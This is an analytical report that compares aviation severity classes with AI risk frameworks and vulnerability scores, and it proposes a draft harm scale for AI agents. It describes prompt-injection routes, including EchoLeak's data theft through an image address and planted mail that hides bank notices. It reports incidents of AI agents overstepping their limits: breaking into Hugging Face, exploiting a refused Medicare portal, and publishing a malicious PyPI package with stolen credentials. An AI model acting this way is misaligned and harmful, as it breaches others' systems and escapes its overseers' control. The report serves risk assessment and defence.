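A system's designers can also argue directly that it is safe, without using levels. Engineers call this argument a safety case, or more generally an assurance case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a definition of it as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence". The designers start with a broad claim, such as "the signalling system keeps trains apart", and break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

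*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) extends these cases to attacks by examining how security affects an existing safety case and outlining a method for assessing the risks. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues apply the approach to a smart device in another paper whose title begins the same way, and argue that a safety demonstration is incomplete without security. NPSA, Britain's protective security authority, takes the same position in *Security-informed safety* (2023).

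For the navigation database in the earlier examples, a safety case might claim that the aeroplane will not follow a false approach path, because the supplier checks the data, two computers compare their results and a terrain warning alerts the pilots. A security reviewer asks how an attacker could make each of these reasons fail. The comparison would not catch a tampered file, because both computers load the same one. The engineers add the claim that the computers reject any database without a valid signature, and support it with the record of attempts to break the signature check. They also need a claim that nobody can steal the signing key. If the same attacker could silence the terrain warning, the engineers can no longer use it as a separate reason.

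#### What the argument gains

An argument can cover anything that matters to safety, including effects that a table leaves out. An engineer who claims that an attack on one aeroplane will not spread to the fleet has to support the claim with evidence, such as separate keys for each aeroplane. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), the revised British code of practice PAS 11281, covers risks that look minor in isolation but matter more once connected systems depend on one another. An aviation example is minor faults on fifteen aircraft that together overload one controller.

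Readers of an argument can also challenge its reasons. They can find the assumption that the airline protects its laptops, for example, and ask for proof. Someone who sees only "SAL 3" has to trust the steps that led to it.

#### What it loses

A table sets a minimum. Under ED-203A, a manufacturer can't use a written argument to justify a catastrophic threat condition with a moderate level of threat. Without the table, a well-written argument might persuade a tired or inexperienced reviewer. Levels also help buyers and suppliers, because a manufacturer can ask for a SAL 3 component in one line, whereas an argument may depend on details of the aircraft that the supplier never sees.

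The evidence can also be thin. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reviewed published work and found 16 studies that created complete security cases, five of which included no example of the evidence. The studies focused much more on the argument than on the evidence. Research papers may leave out evidence that a manufacturer would have to supply, but an argument without evidence offers little assurance. Little guidance explains how to structure a combined argument for safety and security, according to *Security Informed Safety* (2025) from SCSC, a British association for safety engineers.

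Carmakers use both ratings and written arguments. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that ISO/SAE 21434 recommends a cybersecurity case in addition to its ratings. Stroud quotes a proposed interpretation of UN Regulation No. 155 under which manufacturers may use claims, arguments and evidence to justify their design decisions. Aviation could similarly keep its matrix as a minimum and ask for a written argument on what the matrix doesn't cover, starting with the number of aircraft one attacker could reach.

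## What severity scales already exist for harm by AI systems?

AI developers, security organisations and lawmakers already grade AI systems in several ways, and some of their terms sound like aviation's. "Critical", for example, is a grade in OpenAI's safety rules, in Microsoft's ratings of software flaws and in the most widely used scoring system for such flaws, with a different meaning in each. The aviation scale has four properties that let manufacturers use it to decide on protections:

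- Each class describes an end effect, meaning what happens to the aircraft and the people in it, whatever the cause.
- The classes run in order from harmless to worst.
- Every effect on safety belongs in some class, even if the class is "no safety effect".
- The class determines what the manufacturer has to do.

### What developers' frameworks grade

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies for severe risks. The policies share the idea of a capability threshold, the point at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and call for new protections. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all changed in important ways since 2025.

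#### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to it: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In each area, a model can be graded High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, or Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

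OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to make a known biological threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering itself through connected equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. Under the 2025 text, it halts further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

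OpenAI's High and Critical levels both concern severe harm and differ mainly in how much the model adds to what people could already do. The aircraft classes hazardous and catastrophic differ in how much harm the failure would cause. OpenAI only tracks an ability if the resulting harm would be "net new", or out of reach with older tools, whereas an aircraft failure condition keeps its class even if other failures could cause the same crash.

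OpenAI's scale also had lower grades until April 2025, when the company stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium. Under the new rules it could release a High model with safeguards, and would consider releasing a Critical one if a rival had already released something similar, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must meet the limit for a catastrophic condition regardless of what its competitors have released.

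No model reached Critical until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave its Astra model that grade for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. The grade had practical consequences, even though OpenAI assigned it to its own model. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI made the model less likely to comply with harmful cyber requests and planned to monitor it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards and to release it to a limited group first. An OpenAI vice president said the measures might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

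A capability grade is only useful if the developer knows what the model can do. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for every model at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

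Constantin's article also covers OpenAI's announcement on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. It is unconfirmed whether the new version has appeared. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews that a model needs to pass, one before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release. The reviewers consider whether the protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". Access depends on how people use a model, so this is a step towards grading the deployment as well as the model.

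OpenAI has also begun to use written arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, and said that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

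#### Anthropic: four separate thresholds

Anthropic's early policy worked more like aviation's. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and matched them with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level.

The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it:

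- could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind;
- has enough access, autonomy and trust in an important setting that it could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, with AI research as the field Anthropic tests for now.

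For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are mostly for developers to make a strong argument that their models won't lead to catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to following them if other developers don't, because it thinks that if careful developers paused, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances. It promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The AI Safety Levels now describe only the protections on existing models, because Anthropic found fixed lists of protections for future models "overly rigid".

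The four thresholds do not form a scale, since a model could cross the third without crossing the second. Anthropic had already written in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Catastrophic risk is also loosely defined, as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, with no figure. The threshold for new weapons is more specific, referring to consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

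The research threshold is the furthest from an end effect. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because AI systems are doing the research. Anthropic defines this as two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year brought three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. That figure can't be converted into a number of people hurt. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that it has been difficult to define measurably.

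#### Google DeepMind: significant and severe harm

Of the three developers, Google DeepMind comes closest to grading the size of the harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as a point at which a model without added protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April 2026 version added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The framework gives no figures for "significant" or "severe", so two assessors could reasonably disagree about where one ends and the other begins. Two of its four risk areas, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, have no tracked levels.

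Before releasing a model that has reached either level, Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk, and at a critical level it also needs a safety case. For each critical level, it recommends a level of security against theft of the model, using a scale by the American research institute RAND. It recommends level 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 if a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 if a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

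Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, which is also the principle behind aviation's SALs. Its requirements are looser, though, because the company may accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model outweigh the risks. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

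### One model, two agents

All three frameworks are mainly about what a model could do, and most agents will do far less. Suppose two companies build agents on the same model. One sorts newsletters, and the other orders medicines for a hospital and can change the doses. If an outsider plants false instructions in something the agents read, the first might delete a newsletter and the second might kill a patient, even though the model has the same capability grade in both.

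An older model that is below every threshold could also order a fatal dose, because that takes no special ability once the agent has access. A death in one hospital is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI defines it that narrowly to give the worst risks enough attention, and handles lesser harms through its other safety work. The hospital can therefore learn very little from the developer's grade about the safeguards its agent needs.

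Some thresholds do depend on use. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Google DeepMind's acceleration level describes an effect that a model has already helped cause. Both concern dangers to society as a whole, so neither would help grade the hospital's agent.

### Scores for security flaws

Software security has its own severity scales, which organisations use to decide which flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10 and labels scores of 9 and above critical. The base score combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw with its effects on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Version 4.0 has optional entries for danger to people, but they don't count towards the base score.

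This works for much of what goes wrong in AI products, according to Intigriti, a company that helps organisations collect reports of security flaws. It does not work for harmful or misleading answers or unsafe use of tools, which can do real damage without fitting any of the three categories of effect. Intigriti recommends that each customer write its own scale based on its worst-case harms. Such a scale would be closer to aviation's, but companies could then mean quite different things by "high".

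Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings to AI so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss flaws in the same terms. The ratings cover prompt injection, in which text planted in what an AI system reads makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user. Microsoft rates this flaw critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user clicking on anything. It assesses problems with the content of answers separately.

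Microsoft's description of its critical grade covers privileged actions as different as deleting a holiday photo and paying out a company's savings. The grade also depends on how easy the flaw is to exploit. Aviation rates severity and difficulty separately, so an engineer can see whether a protection makes an attack harder or makes its result less harmful. A combined grade doesn't show this, and it may rise when someone publishes an easier way to exploit a flaw, even though the possible harm is the same.

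These grades mostly affect what happens after somebody finds a flaw. In its matching scale for online services, Microsoft says it uses the ratings to sort reports and always prioritizes those rated important or critical. The AI ratings also affect rewards, and Cyber Security News reports that critical prompt injections that need no user interaction can earn researchers the highest payments.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has designed a score specifically for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The current version, v0.8, dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to a summary of that version, *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, AIVSS starts from CVSS and adjusts for the agent's circumstances, including how independently it acts and which tools it can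 use. The result is again between 0 and 10. A flaw should therefore score higher in the hospital's agent than in the newsletter agent if the hospital's agent has more powerful tools.

OWASP intends the score to help decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it, not just which flaws to fix first. The organisation that runs the agent still makes that decision.

All of these scores rate a known flaw. The hospital's agent has no score until somebody finds a weakness in it, even though it could order the wrong dose through its own error. Aviation's severity classes don't depend on a known flaw, so engineers can use them to decide how carefully to build a system.

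### Scales that start from the harm

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident by its result. The definition covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report such incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, but within 10 days after a death and two days after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

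The definition has only one grade, so one death and a thousand deaths are both serious incidents. The deadlines don't rank severity either, since the deadline for a long power cut is shorter than the one for a death. They presumably reflect how quickly the authorities need to react. Few AI scales attach a legal duty to an end effect. This one does, but the duty arises only after the harm has happened, when it is too late to choose safeguards for the agent that caused it.

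The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses harm before it happens. Under the code, developers are asked to define their own tiers of risk, mainly by capability. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law. The framework includes in systemic risk any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying OpenAI's most advanced models.

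California's SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident with 200 deaths would meet SB 53's threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and leaves statutory figures to separate documents.

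Researchers have built finer scales, such as *AI Harmonics* (2025), which ranks the groups of people an AI system could affect by how severe the harm to each would be. It then uses records of past incidents to calculate how concentrated the damage from each type of harm is in particular groups. The calculation needs only the order of the groups, so nobody has to decide how many times worse harm to one group is than harm to another. The results can show which types of harm deserve attention, but they describe each type across many systems, so they would not help the hospital rate one agent.

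#### Six levels of harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has the scale most like aviation's. It adapts a method that engineers use to estimate risk in complex systems and defines six harm severity levels by the number of deaths, the damage in dollars and the number of jobs lost. Each level also has descriptions of geopolitical, economic, environmental and social effects. The economic descriptions are as follows.

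| Harm severity level | Economic damage |
|---|---|
| 1 | Temporary disruption of an industry |
| 2 | Major product recall and a crisis at a major company |
| 3 | Significant correction in global markets |
| 4 | Vast reduction in global trade and cooperation |
| 5 | Several sizable countries go bankrupt; the global financial system and trade networks collapse |
| 6 | The global economy collapses, or AI captures nearly all value |

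The steps between levels grow as the scale rises. The upper limits come from multiplying numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. For example, multiplying 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 in turn gives running products of 2, 6, 30, 240 and 3,120, though these are not the actual limits for the levels. The paper justifies the growing steps by the way AI's effects can cascade from a local incident to the whole of society.

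Unlike the aircraft classes, the scale could also distinguish an attack on one airliner from an attack on fifty, because its death tolls rise with each level.

The paper first sets limits for deaths, then converts them into equivalent amounts of money and lost jobs. One scale can then cover both an agent that endangers patients and one that only handles payments. But somebody has to decide how many dollars are as bad as a death, and anyone who disputes that rate can dispute the resulting severity level. Carmakers avoid this problem by using four separate scales.

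### How the scales compare with aviation's

The table applies the four tests to each scale. It omits AI Harmonics, which compares types of harm instead of grading a system, flaw or event.

| Scale | What it grades | Defined by end effect? | Ordered? | Exhaustive? | Tied to a requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft severity classes | Effect on one aircraft and the people in it | Yes | Yes, five classes | Yes, for effects on safety | Yes, with review by a regulator |
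| OpenAI | A model's abilities | Partly, through the harm they could lead to | Yes, two grades | No, nothing below High | Yes, under company policy |
| Anthropic | A model's abilities, and in one case its use | Partly | No | No | Partly, as plans and recommendations |
| Google DeepMind | A model's abilities | Partly | Two steps in two of four areas | No | Yes, under company policy, with exceptions |
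| CVSS | A software flaw | No, it stops at the computer system | Yes | For flaws only | No |
| Microsoft's AI ratings | A flaw in an AI product | Partly, combined with ease of attack | Yes | No, content is separate | Order of repair and size of rewards |
| AIVSS | A flaw in an agent | Partly, through the agent's independence and tools | Yes | For flaws only | Advice to whoever runs the agent |
| AI Act's serious incident | An event that has happened | Yes | No, one grade | No | Yes, a duty to report |
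| Harm severity levels | Possible impact of an AI system | Yes | Yes, six levels | Doubtful at the lower end | No |

None of the AI scales passes all four tests. The harm severity levels come closest because they describe end effects and rank them, and aviation's method depends on both. It would be fairly easy to add a requirement to an existing scale of effects, but much harder to turn a list of model abilities into one, because the same ability does different amounts of harm in different places.

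The levels define how bad an impact is but don't specify safeguards, so a hospital that rated its agent at level 1 would not know from the rating what to do next. They are also too coarse at the low end for grading an agent. Aviation has three classes between no effect and catastrophic, and even a catastrophic failure may involve only one aeroplane. Economic level 1 already means disruption across an industry, so an emptied bank account seems to fall below the scale, as would most of the damage a single agent could do to its own user.

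A developer could borrow the missing requirement from OpenAI's framework, where a grade can stop a release or halt development. But OpenAI grades models, which their developer can test before anyone uses them. A harm level depends on the particular agent and its tools, so whoever deploys the agent would have to supply much of the information needed to rate it.

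## Can the harms of an AI agent be graded as an aircraft's are?

Existing scales for AI harm are too coarse for a single agent, and grades for AI models leave out the job an agent does. A scale closer to aviation's would rate the harm a particular agent could do to the people its actions affect. Whether anyone can build one depends on five things that aircraft engineers rely on when they assign a severity class.

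| What the aviation scale relies on | A general-purpose agent | One agent in one job |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of functions | Does whatever its user asks | Has a list of tools and permissions |
| One object to protect, the aeroplane and the people in it | Can affect anyone its actions reach | Can affect mainly the accounts and people it is connected to |
| A known operating environment | Meets any website, file or program | Meets known systems, though outsiders may be able to write to them |
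| A trained crew | Has users with no particular training | Has a known user, and sometimes a bank or administrator who can step in |
| Agreement on the worst effects | Can do many kinds of harm with no common measure | Can do a few kinds of harm, depending on its data and permissions |

### The case against grading agents

A manufacturer can list all of an aircraft's functions because each system, such as the brakes, has a fixed job. A general-purpose agent's functions are harder to list, because it might summarise a contract and then rewrite a payroll program. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points to aviation's hazard classes as a model, and one of its tests of reliability is whether failure modes are well understood and bounded. An agent that accepts any task would struggle to pass that test. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* adds that AI systems can behave in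 unforeseen ways when separate abilities combine.

The harms are also hard to compare. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for agents, lists harms including financial loss, physical injury, psychological distress and misinformation. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on one scale from negligible to catastrophic, with definitions for ten kinds of harm. They concede that the definitions at each level may not be equivalent. Their catastrophic level starts at a million deaths, for example, but they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Aircraft engineers mostly avoid this problem because their classes concern a single kind of harm.

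Aviation's scale also depends on how well the pilots can cope, which largely separates a major condition from a hazardous one. Regulators can assume a certain level of skill because pilots are trained and tested. An agent's user may know nothing about computer security, or may be asleep while the agent works.

### The case for grading one job at a time

The strongest counterargument is that assigning a severity class does not require predicting behaviour. Aircraft engineers assume that a function has failed and ask what would follow. An analyst can likewise assume that an attacker fully controls an agent and ask what the agent's permissions would allow, which doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker wrote the instructions.

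The list of permissions can be short. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded the actions of agents in a simulated office with 24 tools for email, calendars and files. Only ten of the tools could change anything, and a small table recorded whether each one's effects were reversible and whether it gave anyone new access.

A list of tools is not always a complete list of functions, though. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. The assistant could not send email by itself, but an attacker could make it put confidential information in the web address of an image. When the user's software automatically loaded the image, it sent the information to the attacker. An analyst who looked only at the assistant's tools would have missed this route, just as an aircraft engineer can miss an undocumented port.

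The possible harms are even harder to bound for an agent that can browse the whole web or run any code, because it may find a weakness in someone else's system and gain abilities that nobody gave it. The method therefore suits agents with a fixed set of tools much better than general-purpose ones, and open web access or the ability to run any code is a reason not to trust a low grade.

### A draft scale

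Existing work offers some starting points. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues for adapting methods from system safety, and cites earlier work that rewrote a US military standard's severity categories for language models. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), on evaluating chatbot safety for real users, has a seven-point scale of harm to an individual. Its top level groups death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin, while level 4 covers substantial harm from which the person can recover.

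The illustrative scale below keeps aviation's class names, and its safety column comes from the aircraft definitions. The money column rates a loss relative to the victim's income, since €5,000 could be trivial to a large company and disastrous to a family.

| Class | Money, including the cost of repairs | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No loss | Nothing reaches an outsider | No bearing on anyone's health |
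| Minor | Up to a day's income | An outsider learns something of little use, such as the time of a meeting | Some discomfort |
| Major | Up to a month's income | An outsider gets confidential information, but the victim can limit the damage | Distress, possibly injury |
| Hazardous | More than a month's income, up to the ruin of one household or business | The exposure could ruin someone's life or put them in danger | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people |
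| Catastrophic | Ruin of many households or businesses | The exposure puts many lives in danger | Multiple deaths |

A threat condition takes the worst class it receives in any of the three columns. The scale does not cover psychological or political harm, so it would not suit a companion chatbot or an agent that posts news.

Reversibility is a rule for applying the table, not a separate column. An analyst may treat a harm as undone only if the victim would learn of it in time, through a channel the agent cannot alter, and could reverse it without the consent of whoever benefited. This test replaces aviation's assumptions about the crew, and it is stricter because users have no training.

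Owiredu-Ashley's scale, which runs from L0 to L6, treats reversibility differently. A harmless outcome is L0 and a blocked attempt is L1. Actions that affect only the user are L2 if they can be reversed and L3 if they can't. An effect on someone else is L4, giving away or gaining access is L5, and harmful actions that escalate over several steps are L6. These levels are easy to assign from a log, but they don't measure the size of the harm. Telling an outsider the time of a meeting is L4, while permanently deleting the user's only copy of the accounts is L3. The draft scale would usually rate the deletion as worse.

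### An agent that reads mail, keeps a calendar and pays invoices

Suppose a joinery business earns €1.2 million a year, or about €100,000 a month and €3,300 a day. Its owner uses an agent that reads and summarises her mail, adds and changes appointments in her calendar, and pays invoices that arrive by email. It can pay up to €20,000 per invoice without her approval, from an account that holds €150,000. It can invite people to appointments but cannot send ordinary email.

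Anyone can send the owner a message with planted instructions. The analyst assumes that the agent follows them, then checks how each function could stop, go wrong or be used by the attacker.

- The agent stops working. The owner reads her own mail and pays bills by hand, so the effect is minor.
- The agent moves or deletes appointments. She wastes part of a day putting the calendar right, which is also minor.
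- The agent copies confidential mail into an invitation to an outsider. The mailbox contains customers' contracts and employees' sick notes. She can't recall the information, but she can warn the people concerned, so the effect is major.
- The agent pays one false invoice that looks like a regular supplier's. The €20,000 loss is about six days' income, so the effect is major.
- The agent pays false invoices until the account is empty. Eight payments are enough, and the loss is a month and a half's income, so the effect is hazardous.

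The bank emails a notice after each payment, and the owner can cancel payments until midnight. But the notices arrive in the same mailbox that the agent summarises, so an attacker could tell the agent to leave them out, much as someone who tampered with a navigation database might also silence the terrain warning. Under the reversibility rule, the notices therefore don't count towards rating the emptied account as minor.

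One defence in Owiredu-Ashley's experiments removed an agent's email tool, and the share of attacks that the benchmark counted as successful fell from 40% to zero. In one run, however, the agent delivered the message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded the run as a successful defence.

#### Taking away the power to pay

Now the owner changes one permission. The agent can prepare payments, but she has to approve each one in the bank's app, which the agent cannot access.

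| Threat condition | Agent can pay | Agent can only prepare payments |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops working | Minor | Minor |
| It moves or deletes appointments | Minor | Minor |
| It leaks confidential mail through an invitation | Major | Major |
| It pays, or prepares, one convincing false invoice | Major | Major |
| It pays, or prepares, false invoices until the account is empty | Hazardous | Major |

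The agent's worst class falls from hazardous to major because the owner would probably question eight large invoices in a row. But requiring her approval does little to stop a single convincing invoice, because the app shows a familiar supplier's name and a plausible amount. She has no reason to check the account number, just as pilots have little reason to doubt a normal-looking display.

Approval only helps if she reads what she approves. If she taps "yes" to everything, the rating in the last row goes back to hazardous. Pilots' training gives engineers some evidence of how a crew will react, but this analyst has no such training.

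The grades also depend on what people put into the agent's accounts. If the owner began keeping her father's dialysis appointments in the same calendar, a deleted appointment could seriously injure him. The grade of the second threat condition would rise from minor to hazardous without any change to the agent, its tools or its permissions. The developer couldn't foresee this, so whoever runs the agent would need to do the grading and review it when the agent's use changes.

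The harm also depends on the bank's controls. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), every payer, human or agent, is subject to transaction limits, identity checks and fraud scoring. The paper finds few controls between an agent with a cryptocurrency key and a contract that nobody can change afterwards. If the business paid in cryptocurrency, it might have no chance to cancel by midnight and nobody to ask for the money back.

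### Four incidents on the draft scale

Engineers certifying an aircraft rate what could happen, while an incident report describes what did happen. The two can get quite different ratings on the draft scale.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that begins with an email worded like an ordinary business message. When the user later asks the assistant a question, it reads that email along with other material and follows the instructions in it. One instruction is not to mention the email, so the user would notice at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the public disclosure and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so the actual effect was nil. The possible effect was major in most offices, and hazardous where the user could open files that might endanger somebody.

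Even the official scores for this flaw differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both used CVSS and agreed that the attack was easy and the loss of confidentiality serious. The detailed ratings reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) show that only Microsoft judged the effect to have spread beyond the vulnerable component and slightly affected the correctness of data. Neither judgement depends on whose secrets were at risk. Under the CVSS formula, the spread alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the effect on correctness accounts for the rest.

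In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics refused it access. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Officials said the portal held only aggregated statistics, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

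The actual harm to individuals was minor at most. A grader who treats the program files as confidential could call the harm major, because the files might help a later attacker. The possible harm depends on what else somebody could have reached from that server, which is unconfirmed. Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion for nearly three months, until OpenAI reported it. Under the draft scale's reversibility rule, a more harmful change to the server would have received no credit for being reversible.

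Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test of its Mythos 5 model in an exercise that involved breaking into a fictional company's network. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

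That is major on the draft scale, because an outsider obtained confidential information but the company could change its credentials. It is harder to say how severe the effect could have been, since anyone who installed the package would have run it. PyPI's security systems removed the package, but a slower response could have made the outcome hazardous.

Anthropic ranks its incidents differently depending on whether it is judging their impact or the model's behavior. In July, it said the incident with the most serious impact was one in which a model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In its September assessment, it was most concerned about the package incident because of how the model had behaved. The aircraft scale rates only a failure's effect, but an AI developer may reasonably worry more about a smaller harm if it suggests that the same model could do something much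 worse.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises a case from the security company Mandiant that involved no attack. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive requests to other software in under an hour, and disrupted business transactions. Losing $50,000 would be a major effect for the joinery business, at about half a month's income, but a minor one for a company earning more than about $18 million a year, which would lose less than a day's income. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, the loss falls well below the "substantial" level, which starts at $1 million.

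| Incident | Class by what happened | Class by what could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No effect | Major, or hazardous in some offices |
| Medicare portal | Minor, or major if the program files count as confidential | Depends on what the server could reach |
| Package on 15 systems | Major | Hazardous or worse |
| Accounting agent | Minor or major, depending on the company's income | Higher if the loop had run for longer |

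#### How much would graders disagree?

Owiredu-Ashley tested agreement by giving three AI models the same logs and the L0 to L6 scale. Their grades matched those given by a fixed set of rules on 86% to 97% of 188 runs. The models' agreement with one another was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

That is encouraging, but these graders had an easier job than an aircraft assessor. The logs described actions that had already happened, and the scale depends on facts such as whether a message went to an outsider. Nearly all the harmful behaviour came from one older model in one simulated office. Even so, the graders all rated every chain of escalating actions as L4 instead of L6, because they judged each chain by its worst single action and missed the sequence.

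The four incidents suggest that people using the draft scale would disagree mainly about facts outside the log, such as the victim's income or what a stolen file could reveal. The business that runs an agent knows many of these facts in advance. A worked example for each class would help with the rest, as it would with rating attack difficulty in aviation.

### Overstepping without an attacker

The draft scale can grade the Medicare incident, but aviation's rules don't clearly cover its cause. The FAA's definition of an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI) requires human action. The access to the portal was unauthorized, but OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending, and no person set out to break in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying its models "took actions we did not intend".

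Even the innocent mechanic's infected USB stick counts as an IUEI only because someone wrote the malware to do harm, and nobody wrote code to do harm in the Medicare incident.

The package incident is more ambiguous. Anthropic's staff told the model to attack, but they meant the target to be a fictional company. The incident resembles an IUEI if intending an attack is enough, but not if the person must have intended the unauthorized access that occurred.

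There is a reasonable case for calling these events ordinary failures. A designer could write a requirement that the agent must not get around access controls, and treat any breach as a development error. The accounting agent's loop fits this description well. But an agent that oversteps behaves differently from a faulty program. The Medicare agent looked for another route after the portal refused its request, which a conventional program doesn't do when a check stops it.

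An AI agent's behaviour may also vary between attempts. One of Anthropic's test models stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that attempt, it continued the attack in most cases. A single result, even a good one, is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do next time.

The distinction matters because aviation regulators ask for different evidence about failures than about attacks. If the safety team and the security team each assume the other is responsible for cases where an agent oversteps, nobody may analyse them.

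Severity, at least, needs no new category for AI agents, since the same damage is equally severe whatever caused it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer for a user and cause damage without being given malicious instructions. It scores the harm from 0 to 100, with easily reversed disruption at 50 and results such as deleted critical files or leaked confidential data at 100. The same scores could apply to damage caused by an attacker.

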